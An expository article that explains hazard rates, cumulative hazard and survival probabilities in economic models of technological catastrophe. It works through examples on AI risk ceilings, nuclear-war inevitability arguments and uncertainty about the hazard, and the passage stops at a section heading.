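# Survival Functions and Cumulative Hazard in Economic Models of Technological Catastrophe

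## What are a hazard rate, a cumulative hazard and a survival probability?

Economists who study technological catastrophe need to compare futures in which the danger differs in size and timing. One policy may accept more danger this decade to reduce it later, while another spreads the same danger over centuries. They compare such futures using three quantities from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event: the hazard rate, the cumulative hazard (a running total of that rate) and the survival probability (the probability of getting through to a given date without the event). Here the event is a catastrophe that permanently ends human civilisation or its welfare, and it can happen only once. The usual candidates for its cause are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

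The mathematics was developed long before this use of it, to study human lifetimes and equipment failure. Actuaries still call the hazard rate the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate, as *Chapter 14 Survival Models*, a statistics text, points out. Economists used the mathematics for durations such as spells of unemployment before any of them applied it to civilisation. *The mortality of companies*, which applies the same tools to firms, can measure survival directly as the fraction of a cohort of firms still alive after a given number of years. The same formula applies to civilisation, but there is only one human civilisation, so its survival probability can't be measured this way.

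### The definitions

Let T be the unknown date of the catastrophe, measured from today. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by date t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t).

It starts at S(0) = 1 and can only stay level or fall.

The hazard rate δ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at t, given that it has not happened before. Formally, it is the limit of

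Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given T ≥ t) / Δt

as the interval Δt shrinks to zero. Over a short interval, then, the chance of catastrophe is about δ(t)Δt.

The cumulative hazard Λ(t) is the hazard rate added up from today to date t:

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds.

Λ(t) is the area under the graph of the hazard rate up to time t. The total hazard, Λ(∞), is the area under the graph over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this area cumulative risk and label it X. Long-run survival, S(∞), is the limit of S(t) as t goes to infinity.

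The hazard rate at any date is conditional on the catastrophe not having happened before then. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for ever. A person alive 1,000 years from now faces a 0.1 percent chance that the catastrophe comes that year. Seen from today, the chance that it comes in that year is only about 0.037 percent, because civilisation may not last that long. In general, the probability density of the catastrophe at date t, seen from today, is δ(t)S(t).

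### From the hazard rate to the survival probability

Cut the span from today to date t into n short intervals of length Δt. If the hazard rate at the start of interval i is δᵢ, the chance of catastrophe during that interval, given survival up to it, is about δᵢΔt. The chance of getting through is therefore about 1 − δᵢΔt. To reach t, civilisation must get through every interval in turn, so the chances multiply:

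S(t) ≈ (1 − δ₁Δt)(1 − δ₂Δt) … (1 − δₙΔt).

Multiplying these factors does not require the intervals to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on survival up to that point.

*Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (Viljanen, Airola and colleagues, 2017) applies the same argument to players who quit a mobile game. In its example, half of 1,000 players leave after the first session, and a fifth of those remaining leave after each of the next two. After three sessions, 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 320 players remain.

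For a hazard that acts continuously, the intervals have to shrink. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms ln(1 − δᵢΔt). When x is small, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, with an error of about x²/2. Adding up the main terms gives −(δ₁Δt + … + δₙΔt), which tends to −Λ(t) as the intervals shrink. The errors vanish in the limit: each is proportional to (Δt)², there are only t/Δt of them, and so their sum is proportional to Δt. (The hazard rate has to stay bounded up to t for this to work.) What remains is ln S(t) = −Λ(t), or

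S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)).

The same result has a second form, which is often handier in economic models. Over a short interval, survival falls from S(t) to about S(t)(1 − δ(t)Δt). Dividing the change by Δt and letting the interval shrink gives

Ṡ = −δS, with S(0) = 1,

where Ṡ is the rate of change of S. In words, the survival probability shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the hazard rate. Dividing both sides by S shows that ln S falls at the rate δ, and integrating from 0 to t leads back to the exponential formula. That is the short proof in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the two forms side by side as equivalent.

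### Why a hazard rate is not a probability

A hazard rate has units, such as "per month" or "per year", and its numerical value depends on the unit, as a speed's does. It can exceed 1, unlike a probability, which has no units.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models limits on the pace of frontier AI development. Its numerical scenario covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts at nearly everything. At the end of the scenario the hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month, which is equivalent to 14.4 a year or about 0.04 a day. None of these figures is the chance of catastrophe within a month. The product rule gives that chance if the rate stays at 1.20 throughout the month. Treating the month as a single interval gives a survival probability of 1 − 1.20, which is negative because the interval is far too long. Two intervals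 give 0.16, ten give 0.279 and thirty give 0.294. As the number of intervals grows, the survival probability approaches exp(−1.20) = 0.301, so the chance of catastrophe within the month is about 70 percent.

The cumulative hazard Λ(t) has no units, but it can take any value from zero to infinity, so it is not a probability either. If a catastrophe could strike repeatedly, always at the given hazard rate, Λ(t) would be the average number of strikes by date t, and exp(−Λ(t)) would be the probability of no strike by then.

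### Converting between hazard and probability

Writing P for the probability that the catastrophe happens by a given date, the conversion runs both ways:

P = 1 − exp(−Λ) and Λ = −ln(1 − P).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard Λ is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability P of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. When Λ is small, P is roughly Λ − Λ²/2, so treating the two as equal at this scale causes little error.

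At higher values, the cumulative hazard and the probability of catastrophe diverge. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to Λ = ln 4, about 1.386. (Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a judgment, not an estimate.) Halving the hazard rate at every date lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.693, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 50 percent, not to 37.5. Cutting the hazard rate tenfold lowers the probability to about 13 percent. A policy that removes a fixed share of the hazard thus removes a smaller share of the probability, and the difference between the two shares grows with the initial cumulative hazard.

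The probability of catastrophe over a period determines the area under the hazard curve but not the curve's shape. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard of 1.386 comes after month 15.1, so the chance of surviving to that month is about 71 percent. If the hazard were instead constant at 0.077 a month, that chance would be about 31 percent, although the chance of surviving all 18 months would still be 25 percent. The difference matters greatly to anyone who hopes to use the early months to prepare.

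### A constant hazard over long spans

In the simplest case, the hazard rate δ is constant, so Λ(t) = δt and S(t) = exp(−δt). A rate of 0.1 percent a year gives the following results.

| Years from today | Cumulative hazard Λ | Survival probability S | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

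A hazard that hardly registers within one lifetime leaves almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. The survival probability reaches one half after 693 years. The average waiting time is longer, 1,000 years, because a few lucky histories run on for a very long time and pull the average up. (The average equals the area under the survival curve, which for a constant hazard is 1/δ.)

The survival probability here depends only on the product of the rate and time, so a hazard of 0.01 percent a year gives the same 0.368 after 10,000 years that the table shows for 0.1 percent after 1,000. Over long spans, an error in the rate that would seem trivial for a single year can therefore make the difference between survival being likely and very unlikely.

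A constant hazard also has no memory. The probability of lasting from one date s to a later date t, for those who reach s, is in general

S(t)/S(s) = exp(−(Λ(t) − Λ(s))),

and with a flat hazard this depends only on the length of the gap. A civilisation that has come through its first 1,000 years at 0.1 percent a year has a chance of 0.368 of coming through the next 1,000, exactly as it had at the start. Past survival has earned it nothing.

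### Several sources of danger

Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a hazard rate of 0.04 percent a year and engineered pandemics have one of 0.06 percent. The total hazard rate is their sum, 0.1 percent a year. The probability of surviving both risks for 1,000 years is the product of the separate survival probabilities, exp(−0.4) = 0.670 and exp(−0.6) = 0.549. This product is exp(−1) = 0.368, the value in the table, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

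Each source's hazard is defined here as the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe comes from that source now, given that no catastrophe has come from any source so far. These hazards sum to the overall hazard even if the sources are not independent, as long as two sources cannot cause a catastrophe at the same instant.

The stronger claim is that 0.670 would be the probability of surviving nuclear war if it were the only danger. This requires that the dates at which the two dangers would strike are independent, and that removing one danger would leave the hazard from the other unchanged. Both conditions can fail. Suppose a world war has a 10 percent chance of happening, would cause both disasters, and is the only thing that could cause either. The probability of surviving each danger alone is then 0.90. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81, but the probability of surviving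 both dangers is 0.90, because the same war causes both. Dependence can also work the other way, when measures against one danger make another worse.

Gan's model adds hazards in two places. It sums the hazard from operating an AI system of a given capability and the hazard from building a more capable one. It also divides a ceiling on the total hazard, 0.0492 a month, among three companies, at about 1.6 percent each. If the total stays at its ceiling for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month is 4.8 percent. The division is arithmetically sound, but treating the 1.6 percent as a company's own risk, the risk that would remain if its rivals shut down, assumes that rivalry does not itself make each company more dangerous.

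### One-off gambles

Some dangers come at a single moment, rather than building up over time. A society can run an experiment once, with probability p of catastrophe, which immediately multiplies its survival probability by 1 − p. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an earlier model by the economist Charles Jones as a "Russian roulette" model of technology, and Russian roulette follows the same arithmetic. If a revolver has one bullet in six chambers and the cylinder is spun before each pull of the trigger, each pull multiplies the survival probability by 5/6. After five pulls, it is about 0.40.

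When a continuous hazard and one-off gambles occur together, the survival probability is the product of the two parts:

S(t) = exp(−Λᶜ(t)) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

Here Λᶜ is the cumulative hazard from the continuous part alone, and the brackets cover every gamble taken up to t. *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025) states this mixed formula in general form and credits Gill and Johansen (1990). If the continuous hazard rate is 0.01 a month and one gamble during the year carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the probability of surviving the year is 0.887 × 0.90, or about 0.80, regardless of the day on which the gamble is taken.

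The formula S = exp(−Λ) still holds if each gamble with probability p of death adds a jump of −ln(1 − p), rather than p, to the cumulative hazard. *Survival analysis*, a set of lecture material hosted at Stanford, states this explicitly. A 10 percent gamble adds 0.105, an even gamble adds 0.693, and certain death adds an infinite amount, which brings S to zero.

### What the set-up assumes

The framework allows for only one catastrophe, after which nothing further can happen. A war or plague that kills much of humanity but leaves the rest to recover is not a catastrophe in this sense, and it affects the calculation only if it changes the hazard rate afterwards. Other economists model recoverable disasters directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their own approach with that of Martin and Pindyck, who treat catastrophes as proportional cuts in consumption.

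Even models with a single irreversible event differ in what that event is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and in the main calculations counts the hazard only during the 18-month scenario, or longer if a slower policy extends it. The two survival probabilities use the same formula but measure different things, so a figure such as 75 percent is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which event and period it covers.

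The derivation also takes the hazard path as given in advance. The hazard rate can still depend on technology or safety spending, as it does in most of the economic models, because fixing the paths of those variables also fixes the hazard path. The formula does not apply directly when the hazard rate is unknown or depends on chance events along the way. The survival probability is then the average of exp(−Λ) over the possible hazard paths, which generally differs from exp(−Λ) calculated for the average path.

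Older uses of survival analysis also commonly assume that the survival curve falls to zero, because every person dies and every machine eventually breaks. Economists of catastrophe drop this assumption. Viljanen and colleagues mention in passing that in some applications the curve need not fall to zero. Statisticians then call the distribution of T "improper", because there is some probability that the event never happens. For a civilisation, the outcome of interest is that the catastrophe never happens, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this in their model, where S(∞) is positive exactly when the total hazard is finite.

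## When does the probability of surviving forever stay above zero?

The link between a finite total hazard and a positive chance of lasting forever follows from the formula S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)) in a few lines. The hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative hazard Λ(t) never falls. A quantity that never falls either approaches some finite number or grows past every bound. If Λ(t) approaches a finite number L, the survival probability approaches exp(−L), which may be tiny but is positive. If Λ(t) grows past every bound, exp(−Λ(t)) drops below every positive number and its limit is zero. There is no other possibility, so

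S(∞) > 0 exactly when Λ(∞) < ∞.

As long as the hazard rate stays bounded, any finite period, even the first million years, adds only a finite amount to the cumulative hazard. Whether the total is finite, and so whether S(∞) is positive, depends entirely on the hazard rate after that period. The early years do affect the size of S(∞). A cumulative hazard of 2 over the next century multiplies it by exp(−2), or about 0.135, however safe the world becomes afterwards.

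Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world is on course to grow ever safer. Someone who thinks the hazard is high today but still hopes for a very long future must therefore expect the hazard to fall a long way. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner associate with the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord.

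### An endless series of gambles

The same question arises for a society that takes separate gambles without end, such as one dangerous experiment a year. Let pᵢ be the chance that gamble i causes the catastrophe, given survival up to it, and let every pᵢ be below 1. The probability of surviving all the gambles is the infinite product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

and this product is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

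Suppose the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. Since 1 − p never exceeds exp(−p), the product (1 − p₁)⋯(1 − pₙ) never exceeds exp(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the product does too.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then there is some number N beyond which the remaining pᵢ add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of the later gambles goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so anyone who gets through the first N has a better than even chance of getting through all the rest. The chance of getting through the first N is positive too, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive number. (The requirement that every pᵢ be below 1 matters here. A single gamble with p = 1 adds only 1 to the sum, but nobody survives it.)

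Two sequences of annual risk that both start at 1 percent show how much the speed of decline matters. If the chance of catastrophe is 1/100 this year, 1/101 next year, 1/102 the year after and so on, the chances of surviving each year are 99/100, 100/101, 101/102 and so on. Their product over n years is 99/(99 + n), because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. This survival probability is about 50 percent after 100 years and 9 percent after 1,000, and it tends to zero. If the annual risks are instead 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on, where the denominators are the squares of 10, 11, 12 and the numbers that follow, a similar cancellation shows that the survival probability never falls below 90 percent.

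### Four hazard paths

With any constant hazard rate δ > 0, the cumulative hazard δt grows without limit, so S(∞) = 0. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if a civilisation's technology freezes at a level with a positive hazard, long-run survival is impossible, even if further growth would have made it possible.

Suppose instead that the hazard rate declines exponentially from a starting value δ₀, at a proportional rate k:

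δ(t) = δ₀e^(−kt), so Λ(t) = (δ₀/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) and Λ(∞) = δ₀/k.

The total hazard, δ₀/k, equals the hazard that the starting rate would build up in 1/k years if it never fell. With δ₀ = 0.1 percent a year and k = 1 percent a year, the total hazard is 0.1 and S(∞) is 0.905, the same as the chance of surviving one century at the starting rate. With k = 0.1 percent, the total is 1 and S(∞) is 0.37. Any positive k keeps S(∞) above zero, but S(∞) is small when k is small relative to δ₀. With k = 0.01 percent, for example, the total hazard is 10 and S(∞) is 0.00005.

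A power law declines more slowly in the long run than any exponential:

δ(t) = a(1 + t)^(−κ).

For κ other than 1, the cumulative hazard is

Λ(t) = a[1 − (1 + t)^(1−κ)]/(κ − 1).

If κ is above 1, the term (1 + t)^(1−κ) shrinks to zero and the cumulative hazard approaches a/(κ − 1). If κ is below 1, both grow without limit.

The boundary, κ = 1, needs its own calculation. The integral of a/(1 + t) is a ln(1 + t), so

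S(t) = (1 + t)^(−a).

The logarithm grows very slowly, but it has no ceiling. Survival therefore falls to zero, although the hazard rate does too.

The table compares these paths when each starts at 0.1 percent a year and t counts years.

| Hazard path | Total hazard Λ(∞) | S after 1,000 years | S after 1 million years | S(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | infinite | 0.368 | about 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, k = 1% | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
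| Exponential, k = 0.1% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Power law, κ = 2 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Power law, κ = 1 | infinite | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0 |
| Power law, κ = 0.5 | infinite | 0.941 | 0.136 | 0 |

The power laws look safe early on because the formula makes them fall quickly at the start. With κ = 1, the hazard rate halves in the first year. Replacing 1 + t with 1 + t/100 makes that first halving take a century, which lowers the probability of surviving a million years at κ = 1 from 0.986 to 0.40. The probability of surviving forever is still above zero only when κ is greater than 1.

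### Why a vanishing hazard is neither enough nor always necessary

A civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all time is finite. A hazard rate that tends to zero can still fall too slowly to meet this condition, as it does under the power law with κ = 1 and in the series of gambles at 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on.

S(∞) can be positive even if the hazard rate does not tend to zero. Suppose a civilisation is perfectly safe except during one crisis per century, when the hazard rate is 10 percent a year. The first crisis lasts a year, and each later one lasts half as long as the one before. The total hazard is 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.2, so S(∞) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, even though the hazard rate returns to 10 percent every century. The average hazard rate from today to date t, Λ(t)/t, does have to tend to zero, because Λ(t) stays below a fixed number while t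 grows without limit. The difference between the two rates is one reason for the "roughly" in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement that the world must be on course to grow ever safer.

If the hazard rate δ(t) never rises, it must tend to zero for the probability of surviving forever to stay above zero. Otherwise it would stay above some positive floor c, and the cumulative hazard by date t would be at least ct, which grows without limit. The rate must also fall faster than 1/t. Because it never rises, it is at least δ(t) throughout the second half of the period from today to date t, so that half adds at least (t/2)δ(t) to the cumulative hazard. If the total is finite, the hazard added between t/2 and t must shrink to zero as t grows, and so must tδ(t).

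### Long-run survival and life expectancy

S(∞) = 0 means that the catastrophe happens eventually, but that could take a very long time. With a constant hazard of one in a billion per year, the probability of survival is still 0.99 after ten million years and takes 693 million years to fall to one half, even though S(∞) is zero. On the κ = 1 path in the table, it takes about 10³⁰¹ years to fall to one half.

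Life expectancy, the average date of the catastrophe, is a different measure. It equals the area under the survival curve:

E[T] = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt.

We can see why by dividing the future into short intervals. Each interval adds its length to civilisation's lifetime if civilisation survives through it, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is its length times the probability of surviving that long. These contributions add up to the expected lifetime, which is the area under the survival curve.

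If S(∞) is positive, life expectancy is infinite, because life expectancy is the area under the survival curve and the curve never drops below S(∞). But life expectancy can also be infinite when S(∞) is zero. For the power law with κ = 1, life expectancy is the integral of (1 + t)^(−a), which is 1/(a − 1) if a is above 1 and infinite if a is at most 1. If a = 1 and time is in years, survival is 1/(1 + t), so the chance of lasting one year is one half, the chance of lasting 99 years is 1 percent, and S(∞) is zero. Life expectancy is still infinite because the few histories that last do so for an extraordinarily long time.

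Long-run survival and life expectancy can therefore each be a poor guide on its own. A constant hazard of one in a billion a year gives zero long-run survival and a life expectancy of a billion years. A single gamble today with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and perfect safety for any survivors, does better on both measures, with long-run survival of 0.1 and infinite life expectancy. But the chance of lasting a million years is 0.999 with the constant hazard and 0.1 with the gamble, so most people would surely prefer the constant hazard.

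When Aschenbrenner presented an early draft of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked whether the expected number of lives matters more than the chance of surviving indefinitely, since humanity might have tens of millions of years ahead of it even if extinction is inevitable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time seem far more valuable than any where catastrophe is inevitable, but conceded that a decently long future might come before an inevitable end. He added that if the economy later began to grow in a different way, the relevant quantity might be the probability of surviving until then. That probability is S(t) at a finite date, and calculating it requires no assumption about what happens afterwards.

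Life expectancy is also easy to confuse with the median, the date by which survival has fallen to one half. According to NDTV's *Nuclear Risk Leaves Humanity With Around "35 Years", Warns Nobel Prize Winner*, the physicist David Gross puts the chance of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year, which he calls a crude estimate, and derives an "expected lifetime" of about 35 years. At a constant 2 percent, 35 years is the median, and the mean, or life expectancy, is 50 years. The chance of getting through 50 years without nuclear war at that rate is about 37 percent, though Gross calls the chances of living another 50 years "very small".

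### The outlook for those who have survived so far

For a civilisation that reaches date t, the probability of lasting forever is

S(∞)/S(t) = exp(−(Λ(∞) − Λ(t))).

The difference in the exponent is the hazard still to come. If the total hazard is finite, civilisation has some chance of lasting forever, and that chance, given survival to year t, tends to 1 as t grows because the remaining hazard shrinks to zero. On the exponential path with k = 0.1 percent, the probability is 0.37 today, 0.69 given survival to year 1,000, 0.87 to year 2,000 and 0.99 to year 5,000.

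When the hazard path is known, survival means only that part of the hazard has passed, and is not evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared.

When the total hazard is infinite, the probability of lasting forever is zero at every date. With a constant hazard, the outlook never improves as civilisation ages. On the κ = 1 path, the chance of lasting another 1,000 years, or any other fixed span, tends to 1 as civilisation ages. But the chance of doubling its present age tends to 2^(−a), which is less than 1. With a = 1, that chance is about one half whether civilisation has lasted 1,000 years or a billion. Lasting forever requires infinitely many such doublings, so its probability remains zero.

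### What "forever" means

Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, out of the hazard rate. In their model, "surviving forever" means avoiding every human-made catastrophe. Civilisation would presumably still end in a natural one, after a long and flourishing future.

Adding a constant natural hazard μ turns the survival probability into exp(−Λ(t) − μt), which always falls to zero. The man-made S(∞) still has a practical meaning. If nearly all of the man-made hazard comes well before 1/μ years have passed, life expectancy is approximately

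S(∞) × 1/μ.

S(∞) is roughly the fraction of the natural life expectancy that remains once the dangers of technology are included. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that μ is below one in 870,000 a year. If μ equaled that limit, life expectancy would be about 787,000 years on the exponential path with k = 1 percent and about 320,000 years on the path with k = 0.1 percent. Because μ is estimated to be below the limit, the true figures would be higher.

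A natural limit also makes the boundary between finite and infinite total hazard less important. On the κ = 1 path in the table, the chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe for 870,000 years is about 0.986. If natural causes will end the civilisation at around that time anyway, this path is practically as good as one with S(∞) = 0.986, even though S(∞) is zero on the κ = 1 path.

### Is nuclear war certain sooner or later?

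People have argued since at least 1960 that nuclear war is certain given enough time. The convergence condition applies to the first occurrence of any event, so we can use it to test this claim whether or not such a war would end civilisation.

The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow made an early version of the argument in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address on the duties of scientists. He said scientists know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most.

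The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), dates the claim to 1960 and credits Snow with calling nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". In the address itself, Snow predicted explosions rather than a war, and only if the arms race went unchecked. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, so his condition did not fully hold. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war during those ten years. The statistical argument could not have supported the date in any case. An explosion is 95 percent likely within ten years only if the hazard rate averages about 30 percent a year, and the fact that small chances add up does not show that the rate was that high.

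In 1985, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman made the claim more formal in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* by modelling global war as an "absorbing state", one that the world can enter but never leave. He argued that global war is inevitable as long as the chance of entering that state stays above zero, and he compared deterrence to repeated Russian roulette. He wrote that it makes no difference whether the chance is one in six or one in six hundred, or whether it "varies with time".

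Hellman's conclusion that war is eventually certain holds if the annual chance of war is a positive constant or never falls below some positive floor. It fails if the chance falls fast enough. For example, if the annual chances are 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on, war is possible every year, but the probability that it ever comes is 10 percent.

Hellman's argument about one-off improvements is stronger. *Nuclear War*, his popular version of the argument, argues that a revolver with 600 chambers only delays the death of someone playing Russian roulette, and that halving the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons would not change the inevitability of war. This is correct if the cut lowers the hazard to a new constant level. His further claim that the risks make war "virtually inevitable" over a century depends on their size. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent probability of war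 over a century, and a 95 percent probability requires a hazard of 3 percent a year.

He proposes a second absorbing state, a world that has given up war for good. If the world has a constant chance of reaching that state, war is no longer inevitable. Suppose that, for as long as the world remains armed, the hazard rate for war is 1 percent a year and the rate for lasting peace is 4 percent. The probability that war comes first is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The longer the world goes without war, the more likely it is that lasting peace has already arrived, so the hazard of war, given that none has happened yet, falls towards zero. The cumulative hazard over all time is only 0.22.

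*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) gave the general answer to the inevitability claim four years after Hellman's article. It starts with an arbitrary annual probability of war and multiplies it by a reduction factor each year. If the factor is constant, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. This follows from the rule for separate gambles, because if the chance is p in the first year and each year's chance is r times the last, with r below 1, the chances add up to p/(1 − r), which is finite.

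Nye quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and each year's chance is 80 percent of the previous year's, the probability that one ever happens is 5 percent. The yearly chances sum to 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and an exact calculation from the product of the yearly survival probabilities gives 4.9 percent. Avenhaus and colleagues stress the importance of the reduction factor. In Garwin's example, if the chance fell by only 1 percent a year instead of 20, the eventual probability would be 63 percent.

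Avenhaus and colleagues also point out that war becomes certain, even with continual reductions in its annual chance, if the proportion of each reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the first cut is 20 percent, the next 18 percent, the next 16.2 percent, and so on, each nine-tenths the size of the one before. The cuts add up to a finite sum, so by the product rule the annual chance tends to a positive number rather than to zero. Starting from 1 percent, it falls toward about 0.12 percent but never below it, so war is certain in the long run.

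Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, still writes that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough", and cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support. Their result supports this claim only if the annual risk stops falling or falls too slowly. Rendall includes that condition in his more careful statements, as when he writes that nuclear war is on the way "barring major change". He compares it to murder in a city with ten murders a year, where we can be confident of another murder within the decade unless something drastic happens. He also thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, which would leave little time for such a change.

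Nye objects to the inevitability argument on different grounds. He argues that comparing nuclear risk to coin flips assumes independent probabilities, whereas what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. The chance of war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, but dependence alone does not make war avoidable. If each year's chance of war, given none so far, never falls below 0.1 percent, war is certain in the long run, however strongly one year affects the next. Nye's more important point is that human choices can reduce the odds, though the main question is whether they can keep reducing them.

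In setting out the abolitionists' case, Nye also reports the argument that even halving the risk every year never brings it to zero. That is true, but the risk does not have to reach zero. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the probability that war ever comes is about 2 percent. (The same passage has a 1 percent chance in 40 years becoming 99 percent after 8,000 years. If the risk is constant, the correct figure is about 87 percent, and it takes some 18,000 years to reach 99.)

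In a later chapter, Hellman says that his model is "time-invariant", meaning that the annual risk is constant, and acknowledges that the actual risk has varied a great deal. He also declines to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period. That is sensible when the hazard is constant, because the probability over all time is then always 1. If the hazard falls fast enough, the probability over all time is below 1 and therefore informative, and Garwin's 5 percent is a probability of this kind.

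Garwin's schedule is demanding, however, because it requires the annual chance of nuclear war to fall below one in seven million within about 50 years and to keep falling after that. If governments keep to it for 21 years and then cannot reduce the chance below about 0.01 percent a year, nuclear war is again certain in the long run, but it does not become more likely than not until about 6,500 years from now.

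## What changes when the hazard itself is unknown?

Garwin's 5 percent rests on a hazard path fixed in advance, as does any figure that comes from putting a single Λ into the formula. Nobody knows the real path. A forecaster can still list the paths that seem possible, give each a probability, work out the chance of survival along each one, and take the average:

S(t) = E[exp(−Λ(t))],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average over the possible paths. It is tempting to take a shortcut, which is to average the hazards first and put the result into the formula. The shortcut understates survival.

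### Why the average hazard gives too low a figure

The curve exp(−x) is convex, so it lies above every straight line that touches it. Let m be the average of Λ(t) over the possible paths. The line that touches the curve at m gives, for every x,

exp(−x) ≥ exp(−m)(1 − (x − m)).

Now put Λ(t) in place of x and average both sides. The average of Λ(t) − m is zero, which leaves

E[exp(−Λ(t))] ≥ exp(−m).

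This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only when Λ(t) is the same on every path, that is, when the forecaster is certain of it.

The gap can be very wide over long periods. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that this is at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay about how much weight the distant future deserves, considers someone who finds the two estimates equally credible. If Ng's figure is 0.01 percent, the average hazard is 0.055 percent a year, and over 10,000 years the shortcut of using that average gives a survival probability of exp(−5.5), or 0.4 percent. The correct survival probability averages the two cases, half of 0.00005 plus half of 0.368, which is 18 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility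 that Ng is right.

### Two possible worlds

Some suspected dangers may not exist at all. The essay gives the example of superintelligent AI, which may turn out to be impossible, and quotes Talbot Page's remark that for such a risk "there is only one 'trial'". Suppose, then, that with probability 0.2 the hazard is zero for ever, and that otherwise it is 1 percent a year for ever. The survival probability is

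S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.01t).

After 100 years it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.494. The average hazard, 0.8 percent a year, would have given 0.449.

Given only that civilisation has survived to year 100, the forecaster should state a hazard of about 0.6 percent a year for that year. The probability of surviving that long is 0.494, of which 0.2 comes from the safe world, so the probability of being in the safe world given survival is 0.2/0.494 = 0.405. The probability of being in the dangerous world is therefore 0.595, and multiplying this by that world's hazard of 1 percent a year gives about 0.6 percent.

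| Years survived | Survival probability | Probability of the safe world, given survival | Stated hazard, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80% |
| 100 | 0.494 | 0.405 | 0.60% |
| 200 | 0.308 | 0.649 | 0.35% |
| 500 | 0.205 | 0.974 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.9998 | 0.0002% |

The stated hazard falls almost to zero even though neither world becomes safer. People in the dangerous world face the same 1 percent hazard in year 500 as in year 1. The stated hazard falls because catastrophe is more likely to end the dangerous world, so the longer people survive, the more likely they are to live in the safe one. A government in year 200 would therefore be wrong to credit its safety policy with reducing the hazard from 0.8 to 0.35 percent.

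Statisticians see the same effect in populations. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that a group of two types, each with its own constant death rate, has a death rate that declines with age. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits the result for mixtures of constant hazards to Vaupel and Yashin, and adds that survival data for a whole population are not enough to distinguish a change in the mix of types from a real decline in each individual's risk.

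The warning matters for the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the hazard itself will fall. In Hellman's model with lasting peace, the stated hazard of war falls much as it does in the table, but in that model the world can actually become safer.

### Weitzman's lowest possible rate

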